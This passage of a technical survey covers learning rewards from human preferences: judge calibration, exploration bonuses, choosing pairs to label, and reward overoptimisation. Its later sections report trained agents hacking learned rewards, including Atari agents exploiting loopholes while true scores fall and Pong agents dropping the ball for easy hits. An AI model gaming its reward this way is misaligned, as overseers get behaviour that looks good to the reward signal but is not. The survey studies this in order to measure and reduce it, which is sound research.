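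Human labels sometimes favor different behavior from the supposed true reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one dataset of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, and 55% of the time in another. Carelessness alone would not push the figure above 50%, so people may have been judging something that the reward function does not measure. If so, a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would score below chance when tested against that function.

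### Calibration while the policy changes

Researchers usually measure calibration on a fixed set of examples. In joint training, it also matters whether the probabilities stay reliable as the policy produces new behaviour. A few works from 2026 measure or correct calibration during training.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a much larger model as the judge. The judge did not see the answer key and gave the probability that each answer was correct. They fitted two calibration parameters on 1,024 labelled answers written by other models and then froze the judge. They could check the judge against the answer key, which did not affect the reward, on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during training.

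The new judge's calibration error on these answers was 0.074. A comparison judge, built on the same model but with scores taken from its ordinary next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141. The new judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, with no sign of growing reward hacking. The comparison judge's average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 below.

Halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the new judge and to 75.5% with the comparison judge, but the difference between the judges is within the noise. This is partly because the training algorithm draws eight answers to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average, so an error that shifts all eight rewards equally cancels out. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, which left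 little to learn from. Where only one of the eight answers was correct, the new judge ranked it first 59% of the time and the comparison judge 52%.

The judge's calibration worsened on hard problems. In a separate run, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The judge's average probability that an answer was correct was 0.28, but only 17% were. It had slightly underestimated correctness before, and now overestimated it because the mix of answers no longer resembled the mix used for calibration. The policy still improved, from 72.2% to 74.1%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 75.3%, but the difference between the two policies is again within the noise. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers work for the company that built the judge and ran each reward only once.

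Updating the reward model can restore calibration, at least when preferences change. In simulations reported in *PEARL* (2026), methods that kept learning had a calibration error below 0.03 even after many of the simulated preferences reversed, while the error of a model that was not updated grew with the size of the change. These simulations tested changes in preferences, so they do not show that updates work as well when the policy changes.

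*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a language model to propose improvements. The reward is a second model's prediction of how much each proposal would help, based on a record of past results. Training shifts the policy towards proposals with high predictions, and the record may contain few similar cases, so the predictions can become biased for the proposals the policy now makes. The system therefore periodically carries out some of the highest-rated new proposals and adds their real results to the record. It keeps the reward fixed between these checks.

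## How the learned reward steers exploration

An agent explores when it tries actions that do not currently look best, in case one turns out better than expected. When the reward is known, as with a game score, the agent receives the true reward for each attempt, but when the reward is learned, it receives only the reward model's prediction, which cannot be checked until a judge labels the behaviour. What the agent tries therefore determines where labels can correct the reward model, as well as which actions the agent learns about.

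### Why underestimates last longer than overestimates

Suppose an agent can take one of three routes. It always takes the route with the highest estimated reward, then gets a label giving that route's actual reward.

| Route | True value | First estimate | Estimate after trying B | Estimate after trying A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

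The agent first takes route B, which the reward model overestimates. The label lowers B's estimate to 0.5, so the agent switches to route A, and a label confirms that A is worth 0.6. From then on it always takes A. Route C would earn 0.3 more per trip, but the agent never takes it, so no label raises its estimate. Extra labels do not help because they are all for A.

The agent went to B because the reward model overestimated it, and a label there could correct the error. The agent stayed away from C because the model underestimated it. Overestimates usually do more damage when the reward model is frozen. If the model keeps getting new labels, overestimates tend to be temporary, but underestimates can be permanent because the agent avoids the places where labels would correct them.

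Adding a bonus to the estimates for unlabeled routes changes the outcome. With a bonus of 0.4, routes A, B and C start at 1.0, 1.2 and 0.7. The agent takes B, which loses its bonus once labeled and drops to 0.5, then takes A, which drops to 0.6. C is now highest at 0.7, so the agent takes it, and the label raises its estimate to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.2, C would have stayed at 0.5, below A, and the agent would never have tried it. If C had really been worth 0.3, the larger bonus would have led to one poor trip and used one label.

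In practice, labels are usually comparisons, which makes even overestimates harder to correct. If the policy produces only B, B can be compared only with itself, which doesn't reveal that its reward is overestimated. Casper and colleagues warn that errors become difficult to correct once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives.

A neural network's estimates also depend on one another, so a label on A can raise or lower the estimate for C. Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make this generalisation more reliable. They trained part of the reward network to predict what happens next, using every step the agent had taken, labelled or not. With 50 labels, a simulated four-legged robot reached 83% of the performance achieved with the true reward, compared with 38% without the change.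 A two-legged walker reached 66%, compared with 21%. These figures come from the better of two versions on each task, and one version collapsed on both robot-arm tasks. The method makes each label more useful, but it learns only from behaviour the agent has already tried.

### Bonuses for disagreement

Counting labels works for three routes. It does not work for a robot arm, which almost never repeats exactly the same movement. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the count with disagreement among several reward models. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models on the same labels, with different random starting weights and different batches of data. Where labels are plentiful, the models should converge on similar predictions. Where labels are scarce, their predictions should still differ. The policy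 trains on the average prediction plus a bonus for the spread:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s,a)=\operatorname{mean}_i\,\hat r_i(s,a)+\lambda_t\,\operatorname{std}_i\,\hat r_i(s,a),\qquad \lambda_t=\lambda_0(1-\rho)^t$$

Here $\operatorname{std}$ is the standard deviation across the models, $\lambda_t$ is the weight of the bonus at training step $t$, and $\rho$ in this formula is the rate at which the weight decays. The weight starts at 0.05. If the three models predict 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.4, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the bonus is about 0.01. Each model's output lies between −1 and 1, so the bonus cannot exceed about 0.06 per step. It mostly affects the choice between actions that already look about equally good, although small bonuses can add up over a long run. An underestimate as large as C's could easily persist despite the bonus.

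Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks with a judge that made no mistakes. They added it to PEBBLE, which already gathers varied behaviour before the first label. For the button-pressing task, they added it to an updated version of the 2017 method. The table shows the average success rate over five runs on selected tasks.

| Task | Labels | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
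| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 35% | 51% |

The gains are consistent in direction but uncertain in size. On door closing and sweeping, the method without RUNE averaged 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce exactly these figures, so the whole improvement on each task may come from a single run.

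The researchers also compared RUNE with three bonuses that the agent receives for reaching unfamiliar states, regardless of the learned reward. All three helped PEBBLE learn faster, so some of the benefit comes from trying more things, but RUNE did better than all of them. On the door-opening task, RUNE also brought the learned reward closer to the true one, using a distance measure that is unaffected by reward changes that leave the best policy the same. The researchers measured this distance on states that a random policy visited, so the improvement was not limited to states the trained policy visits.

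The models learn from the same labels, so they can all make the same mistake, and then their disagreement won't reveal it. If all three estimate C's reward at 0.3, the standard deviation is zero and the agent gets no bonus for trying C, even though its true reward is 0.9. Casper and colleagues note more generally that the usual signs of a neural network's confidence can be unreliable.

An uncertainty bonus can also reward noise. More labels reduce some uncertainty, but not the kind that arises when judges are evenly split or answer carelessly. Reward models trained on different batches of these inconsistent labels can keep disagreeing, so the agent keeps receiving a bonus for behaviour it has little left to learn about. Curiosity bonuses based on prediction errors have a similar weakness, because a state that changes at random stays hard to predict however often the agent visits it. RUNE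 shrinks the weight on its bonus over time, which limits how long this problem can last but also ends the search for behaviour whose reward is still underestimated.

Even a bonus based on real uncertainty can waste labels. Suppose the agent has settled on A, worth 0.6, and a fourth route, D, has an estimate of 0.3 that could be wrong by at most 0.2. Labeling D can't change which route is best, because D is worth at most 0.5. But a flat bonus of 0.4 would raise D's score to 0.7 and send the agent there anyway. A rule that compares D's highest plausible value with A's estimate would avoid wasting that label.

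Thompson sampling explores without an explicit bonus by drawing a reward at random from a probability distribution over possible rewards and acting as if it were true. If the distribution gives a route a 10% chance of being the best, the agent tries it about one time in ten. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a version for preference labels, called DPS, which draws two pairs, each containing a possible reward and a model of how the environment responds. It then finds the best policy for each pair and asks a judge to compare their behaviour, so each comparison is between two policies that could be best.

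DPS has a mathematical guarantee that its total regret eventually grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. However, the time its models need to become accurate can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Maintaining a full probability distribution over rewards also takes a great deal of computation for large neural networks, which explains the appeal of using the standard deviation across three models' predictions instead.

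### Choosing which pairs to label

The agent usually produces far more behaviour than people can label, so only some pairs can be compared. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, choosing the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most did worse than choosing at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Methods such as PEBBLE store old experience, and the pairs with the most disagreement often show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces. Labelling them may improve the reward model overall while doing little for the policy.

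In a small navigation task with a budget of eight labels, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. The pairs of clips that PEBBLE chose, whether at random or by disagreement, were typically away from the paths the agent was taking at the time. On three simulated walking and running tasks, the clips PEBBLE chose were unlikely under the current policy. Choosing clips only from recent behaviour, with no other change, considerably improved performance on all three.

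The full method, QPA, picks pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, only the last ten in most tasks. It also draws half of the policy's training data from this recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label. The main experiments again used a simulated judge that made no mistakes. The results below are average scores over five runs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Policy trained on the true reward |
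|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |

QPA did better on every task, but individual runs varied widely. On four-legged walking, for instance, both methods had a standard deviation of about 300. Both nearly failed on the humanoid task with 5,000 labels.

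The case for recent behaviour has a simple mathematical form. Suppose the reward model's average absolute error on the current policy's behaviour is $\varepsilon$. The critic adds up these errors over all later steps, discounted by $\gamma$ each time. The total is at most

$$\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

plus whatever error the critic makes in fitting the learned reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, the reward error can grow a hundredfold, so it pays to keep $\varepsilon$ small where the policy goes.

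This bound covers only the current policy, so in the example of the three routes it would guarantee an accurate value for A but not for C. Labelling recent behaviour therefore cannot replace exploration, and Hu and colleagues distinguish between exploring through the agent's actions and exploring through the choice of clips to label. QPA's learning algorithm gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, and performance fell when they removed it. Performance also fell when they used 20% or 50% of the labels on clips from the whole store of past experience. Old experience contains good behaviour only by chance, so many of those labels went to clips that did not help.

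RUNE and QPA can both be right, because a bonus moves the policy to new behaviour and the labels then go to that behaviour. Hu and colleagues regard the two techniques as compatible. The advice to label recent behaviour matters mainly for methods that learn from stored experience, because methods that learn only from fresh trajectories already draw their pairs from the current policy.

### Exploration in language models

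Most online training of language models draws two or more responses from the policy and relies only on the randomness of the draw for variety. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) calls this passive exploration. If a good kind of response has a probability of one in 10,000, then 1,000 comparisons of two responses each have only about an 18% chance of including it.

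If the reward model underestimates a rare response, the policy produces it even less often. Under the KL penalty, the best policy weights each response by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that InstructGPT worked best with $\beta$ at about 0.01 to 0.02. With $\beta=0.01$, underestimating a response's reward by 0.1 divides its weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A policy trained to this optimum would practically never produce the response that could reveal the mistake.

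Three recent methods, called VPO, XPO and SELM, try to correct this by building optimism into the reward model itself. Optimism here means acting as if uncertain options were as good as the evidence allows. At each round, VPO chooses the reward

$$r_{t+1}=\arg\max_r\Big[\ell(r,D_t)+\alpha\max_\pi J(\pi,r)\Big]$$

where $\ell(r,D_t)$ measures how well the reward explains the labels collected so far and $J(\pi,r)$ is the expected reward minus the KL penalty. Many reward models explain a small set of labels almost equally well. The second term favours those that make some policy look excellent, and the number $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The policy then trains on the chosen reward and so tries responses that could still turn out to be very good. No ensemble is needed, which saves a great deal of computing when each reward model is itself a large language model.

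Li, Oh and Li prove that the plain version of this idea does nothing under the usual KL penalty. The best attainable value has an exact form, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi,r)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Adding 1 to the score of every response raises this value by 1 but leaves the predicted preferences and the best policy unchanged. Raising all scores equally can therefore yield the whole bonus without making the policy explore more.

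Some other penalties are worse. If the penalty uses the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two policies are, the bonus becomes proportional to $\sum_y\sqrt{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. This sum is largest when the policy equals the reference, so the bonus pulls the policy back toward the reference instead of encouraging exploration. The researchers propose a bonus that depends explicitly on the reference policy and more strongly encourages responses the reference rarely produces. They report that it generally beat passive exploration across several penalties and language models, and that the policy sampled more of these rare responses. However, rarity is only a rough guide to which responses are worth labelling, because most improbable text is bad.

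VPO avoids the problem of the shifting constant by subtracting the average score of a fixed calibration policy. Li and Yan show that it can still make unhelpful comparisons. In their example, one of three responses is truly worth 1, the other two are worth 0, and the calibration policy always gives the good one. It is uncertain how each poor response compares with the good one, so optimism makes both poor responses attractive. But VPO draws both sides of each comparison from the current policy, so it compares the two poor responses with each other, and the label provides no information about the good one.

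If the initial policy gives all three responses equally often, the pair sampled in the first round misses the good one with probability $(2/3)^2=4/9$. If that happens, the probability of the good response drops to $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$ or less, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score the reward model is allowed to give. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable objective for up to $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

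XPO and SELM in effect draw one response from the reference policy instead, which creates a different problem. If the reference nearly always gives a poor response, any decent response beats it. The labels then show that two candidates are both better than the reference, but give little information about which of the two is better.

Li and Yan solve this by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and they update the calibration policy in the same way. The previous policy improves along with the current one, so the comparisons stay informative. They prove that total regret grows at most in proportion to $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ over $T$ rounds, with no exponential waiting time. With $\beta=0.1$, halving the bound on average regret per round takes about 4.3 times as many rounds. The proof assumes a fixed list of possible responses and no prompt, a far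 simpler setting than a language model's.

Later work also adjusts the size of the bonus. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods typically apply the same bonus across all tasks, and instead calculates the bonus from the data already collected.

### When the options become too alike

Exploration gives the reward model something to learn only if the two sides of a comparison differ. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\hat r(y)=w\cdot\phi(y)$, where the features $\phi$ might describe a response's length, tone or correctness. For a pair in which the judge preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, one step of training changes the weights in proportion to

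$$(1-\hat P)\,\big(\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-)\big)$$

where $\hat P$ is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the two responses have identical features, the change is zero, whichever one the judge picks. If they differ only in tone, the label can teach the reward model about tone but not about correctness.

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of a language model's output, an effect known as mode collapse. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that found this. If a model always gives the same confident wrong answer, both answers in each pair shown to judges are wrong. The judges can then compare only the wording, and the reward model may learn to give wording too much weight.

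A policy with less varied answers can serve users better. Casper and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is yes. Saying "probably" every time is better than saying yes nine times out of ten and no the tenth. But uniform answers can be poor data for training a reward model, so it can make sense to collect comparisons from a more varied policy than the one people use.

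Pairs can also be too alike at the start of training, when everything the policy does is bad. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, where they used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, as the judge. In a simulated button-pressing task, the robot arm missed the button in many ways, and it was unclear which misses were better. The judge agreed with the true reward on only 58.2% of pairs, and the policy stayed poor throughout training.

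Tu and colleagues then showed the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and discarded pairs where its two answers differed. Agreement rose to 64.8%. Next they had the language model write an imaginary trajectory that came closer to pressing the button than the better of the two real ones, and added it to the training data as the preferred trajectory. Agreement on the real pairs rose to 72.3% with the same judge, because the policy was getting better and the pairs it produced were easier to tell apart.

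The imaginary trajectories address the underestimate of C by putting good behaviour into the reward model's data before the policy has produced it. Human demonstrations can do the same. But the imaginary trajectories may be physically impossible, and the system treats them as better without anyone checking. If the language model gets the task wrong, the reward model learns the same error.

The clips in a useful pair therefore have to be close to the current policy's behavior but different from each other. Hu and colleagues saw problems with both requirements when they varied how many recent trajectories QPA could choose from. With 50, QPA lost its advantage on four-legged running, probably because many of the clips came from outdated policies. With five, its gains were sometimes small, and they suggest that the clips in each pair were too similar to be informative.

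### Optimism and caution

RUNE adds the disagreement between its reward models to the reward. A more cautious method subtracts it, because a high score that the models disagree on may be an error that the policy would learn to exploit. Subtracting the disagreement can therefore steer the policy away from behavior that RUNE would encourage it to explore.

Suppose three reward models score response X at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all three score response Y at 0.65. The average for X is 0.7, and the standard deviation is about 0.28. An optimistic system adds one standard deviation to the average, which gives X a value of 0.98, so it picks X. A cautious system subtracts one standard deviation, which gives X a value of 0.42, so it picks Y.

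Which choice is better depends on whether a label will follow. Suppose Y is truly worth 0.65. If X is truly worth 0.3 and judges are still labelling, the optimistic system loses 0.35 on each attempt until the labels correct it and it switches to Y. If X is truly worth 0.9, the cautious system loses 0.25 on every attempt and collects no evidence that could change its choice. Once labelling has stopped, an optimistic system that overrates X keeps losing 0.35 on each attempt if X is worth 0.3, because the results no longer reach the reward model.

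Optimism about uncertain rewards is justified while labels keep arriving and mistakes do little harm, as in a simulator or with draft responses that only a judge will read. If the reward model is frozen, the label budget has run out, or a single bad action could do lasting harm, caution is justified instead. RUNE becomes less optimistic during training because its uncertainty bonus fades, but it never penalizes uncertainty.

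The KL penalty also makes the policy more cautious, but it applies whether or not the reward model has good evidence about a response, so it also suppresses the responses that exploration is supposed to find. Subtracting the reward models' disagreement is more selective, but it fails in the same case as adding it as a bonus. If all the reward models overrate a response by the same amount, there is no disagreement to subtract or add, so both methods are equally likely to favor that response.

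Engineers can train an optimistic policy to gather comparisons and a cautious one for people to use, instead of choosing a single setting for both purposes. Training two policies takes more computing, and the labels gathered with the optimistic policy cover behaviour that the cautious one may seldom produce. Engineers therefore have to use some of their labels on the cautious policy's responses, because errors there affect users directly.

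## Exploited errors, and what fresh labels correct

A policy in training produces more of whatever its reward model scores highly, including behaviour that scores highly only by mistake. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high learned reward by exploiting such a mistake. Overoptimisation is a stage of training in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses the two terms interchangeably, but either can occur without the other. An assistant that pads its answers on one prompt in twenty is hacking its reward, yet its true reward can still rise if it improves on the other nineteen. The true reward can also fall because of many small errors that nobody would recognise as hacking. A person can spot hacking by reading the policy's responses,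 but detecting overoptimisation requires measuring the true reward over time.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a learned score is the true reward plus an independent random error, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. Over all responses, the error averages zero. Among responses with a learned score of 3, however, the average true reward is 1.5 and the average error is also 1.5, because a response can score high either by being good or by being overscored. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If the true reward $X$ and the error $Z$ are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, then

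$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Under this rule, the policy's true reward is lower than its learned reward, but it still rises whenever the learned reward does. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error alone cannot explain overoptimisation. A fall in true reward requires errors with a different shape, or errors that depend on the behaviour.

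Rare errors in a reward model can be exploited if they are large. Suppose true rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores every response correctly except for one kind. Responses of that kind make up 1 in 10,000, have a true reward of −2, and get a score of 10. A system draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Responses drawn | Chance of keeping a bad one | Average learned score | Average true reward |
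|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | −2.0 |

This reward model ranks about 99.98% of random pairs correctly. Selection still favors the one output it misscores until that output makes up nearly everything the system produces, and the average learned score rises throughout.

The example also explains why fresh labels can help. Labellers would expect to see the bad kind of response once among 10,000 drawn at random, but in most cases when each response has been selected from 10,000. Optimisation that exploits an error therefore makes the error more common in the responses labellers see, as long as labelling continues.

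### Frozen and updated rewards in games

Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2017 by collecting all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. The simulated judge supplied 700 labels for each robotics task and about 5,000 for each Atari game. In Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers reasoned that the agent reaches new situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted at the start captures only part of the true reward.

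Clips at the start of training come from an untrained policy, so this reward model had probably seen little skilled play. A fairer test would freeze a reward model that had already been trained alongside a successful policy. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran that test on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

Their system added human demonstrations to the 2017 loop. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The policy first learned to imitate these recordings, which stayed in its training data throughout. In one version, the system made extra preference labels automatically by marking a clip of the expert as better than a clip of the early policy. The policy then trained for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000. The reward model stayed fixed within each round and trained on new labels between rounds. The full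 budget was 6,800 labels, which in most experiments came from a simulated judge with access to the game score.

To test the effect of freezing the reward model, Ibarz and colleagues took the model from the most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The table compares the results with the average scores from joint training with automatic labels, training on the true reward, and the expert.

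| Game | Joint training | Trained on true reward | Expert | New agent on frozen reward, compared with joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 | no significant gain |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 | no significant gain |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 | no significant gain |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 | much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 | much worse |
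| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 | no significant gain |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 | much worse |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 | no significant gain |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 | no significant gain |

Training a new agent on a finished, frozen reward model did not help significantly in any game, even though the agent got good rewards from its first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent found loopholes, and its learned reward rose while its game score plummeted. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen rewards. They sometimes saw the same pattern during joint training, especially with noisy labels, but the drop in score was temporary. They attribute this to labellers being able to mark down an exploit as soon as it becomes a significant part of what the policy does.

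The frozen runs also train a new agent on an old reward, so the test changes two things at once. Training a new agent this way can fail for its own reasons, which a later section covers. The test still shows that a reward model can be good enough to train one policy well yet contain loopholes that another policy will find.

Demonstrations accounted for much of the agents' progress in the three games where freezing the reward model failed. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels did not help in Hero. Labels correct the scores of behaviour that the policy produces, but in these games a policy trained without demonstrations almost never produced behaviour worth rewarding. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played worse than the agents.

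Fresh labels also left some errors in place. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the agent never learned to surface for air. A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much, so 10 points against 11 gives the same label as 10 against 100. The labels therefore didn't show how much more valuable it was to collect divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies. Errors in the human labels themselves also persisted. In Pong and Breakout, people rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring points, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. More labels from the same people would have strengthened the reward for hitting the ball.

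### The overoptimisation curve in language models

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimises a frozen reward model. They needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the response this model scored higher was labelled as preferred. They then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised against each one by reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ selection. They used no KL penalty except when studying its effect.

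The true reward rose, peaked and fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, whose reward they set to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

In these formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly errors reduce it ($\beta$ here is unrelated to the KL penalty's weight). Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-$n$, and at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the peak's KL divergence for reinforcement learning.

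For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats when choosing from 1,000 responses and about 10 when choosing from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 responses, then used it to successfully predict results at 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite.

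Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$ and higher peaks. More labels also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times made no difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between learned and true reward.

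Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like ending the run early. It made the policy stop moving sooner but did not raise the true reward at any given KL divergence from the starting policy. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same learned reward, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

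Rafailov and colleagues later tested whether these curves generalise to methods that train the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with roughly half the error of a quadratic curve, although their stand-in for the true reward was how often the language model GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model, and a fixed set of labels seems to be enough to cause it.

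Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all possible responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a policy that moves at most $K$ nats, the gain in true reward is at most

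$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit applies even to a policy that knows every reward, because moving $K$ nats allows only a limited amount of selection. The second limit comes from the labels. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy has no evidence about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$.

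Suppose $p$ is 1%. With 10,000 comparisons, the second limit is $\log 201$, or 5.3 nats, and the gain is at most $3.3\sigma$. With a million comparisons, the limit is 9.9 nats and the gain is at most $4.5\sigma$. A hundred times as many labels therefore raise the limit by only 4.6 nats and the maximum gain by 37%. Moving the policy past the limit brings no more true reward and risks overoptimisation.

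Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, smaller models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as the learned rewards, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. But it describes labels gathered in advance from one fixed policy. The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label on one good response provides no information about where better ones might be. Joint training depends on that information, because each round of labels moves the policy towards better responses, which labellers then compare. The gain from new labels could therefore grow faster than logarithmically in joint training, but the theory doesn't predict how much faster.

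### Four rounds of relabelling

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured how retraining the reward model between rounds changes the curve. They worked at a small scale, with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy and reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labellers and provided the true reward.

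The experiment ran for four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model labelled the pairs. A new reward model then trained from the same starting network, and the policy trained on it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the team measured learned and true reward on 2,000 instructions held back from training. Nearly all configurations had eight runs with different random seeds, and one had four. The KL penalty barely constrained the policies. Its weight was only 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its reference lost just 0.02 in reward.

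Wolf and colleagues varied three choices that anyone who retrains in rounds has to make: which labels to use, which reward to optimise and where the policy should start.

| Decision | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the new reward model | newest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, the size of one round | pooling was best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
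| Reward for the policy | newest model; average of all models' scores; lowest of their scores; one model with averaged weights | little difference with small reward models; average and lowest score improved most with larger ones |
| Starting policy | original policy; last round's policy; a blend of the two | restarting from the original policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, policies that moved beyond about 200 nats collapsed, with true reward falling below that of an average response. When the policy restarted from the original model each time, all three ways of choosing labels prevented this collapse by the fourth round. The gap between learned and true reward narrowed, but most methods gained little after the third round. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round regardless of the team's choices.

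The most telling result comes from the reward models trained only on the newest labels. In the fourth round, such a model learned from 1,000 pairs, as in the first round, and the policy started from the same place. But the pairs came from a trained policy instead of the original one, and the collapse disappeared. The source of the labels therefore mattered even when their number did not change, although this configuration had only four runs.

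Pooling combines that benefit with a larger training set. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 pairs to learn from. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models needed about 2,000 before they improved much on chance. Their models and labels were different, but part of pooling's advantage may come from simply having enough data. Pooling needs more computing than the alternatives but no more labels, because it reuses the old ones.

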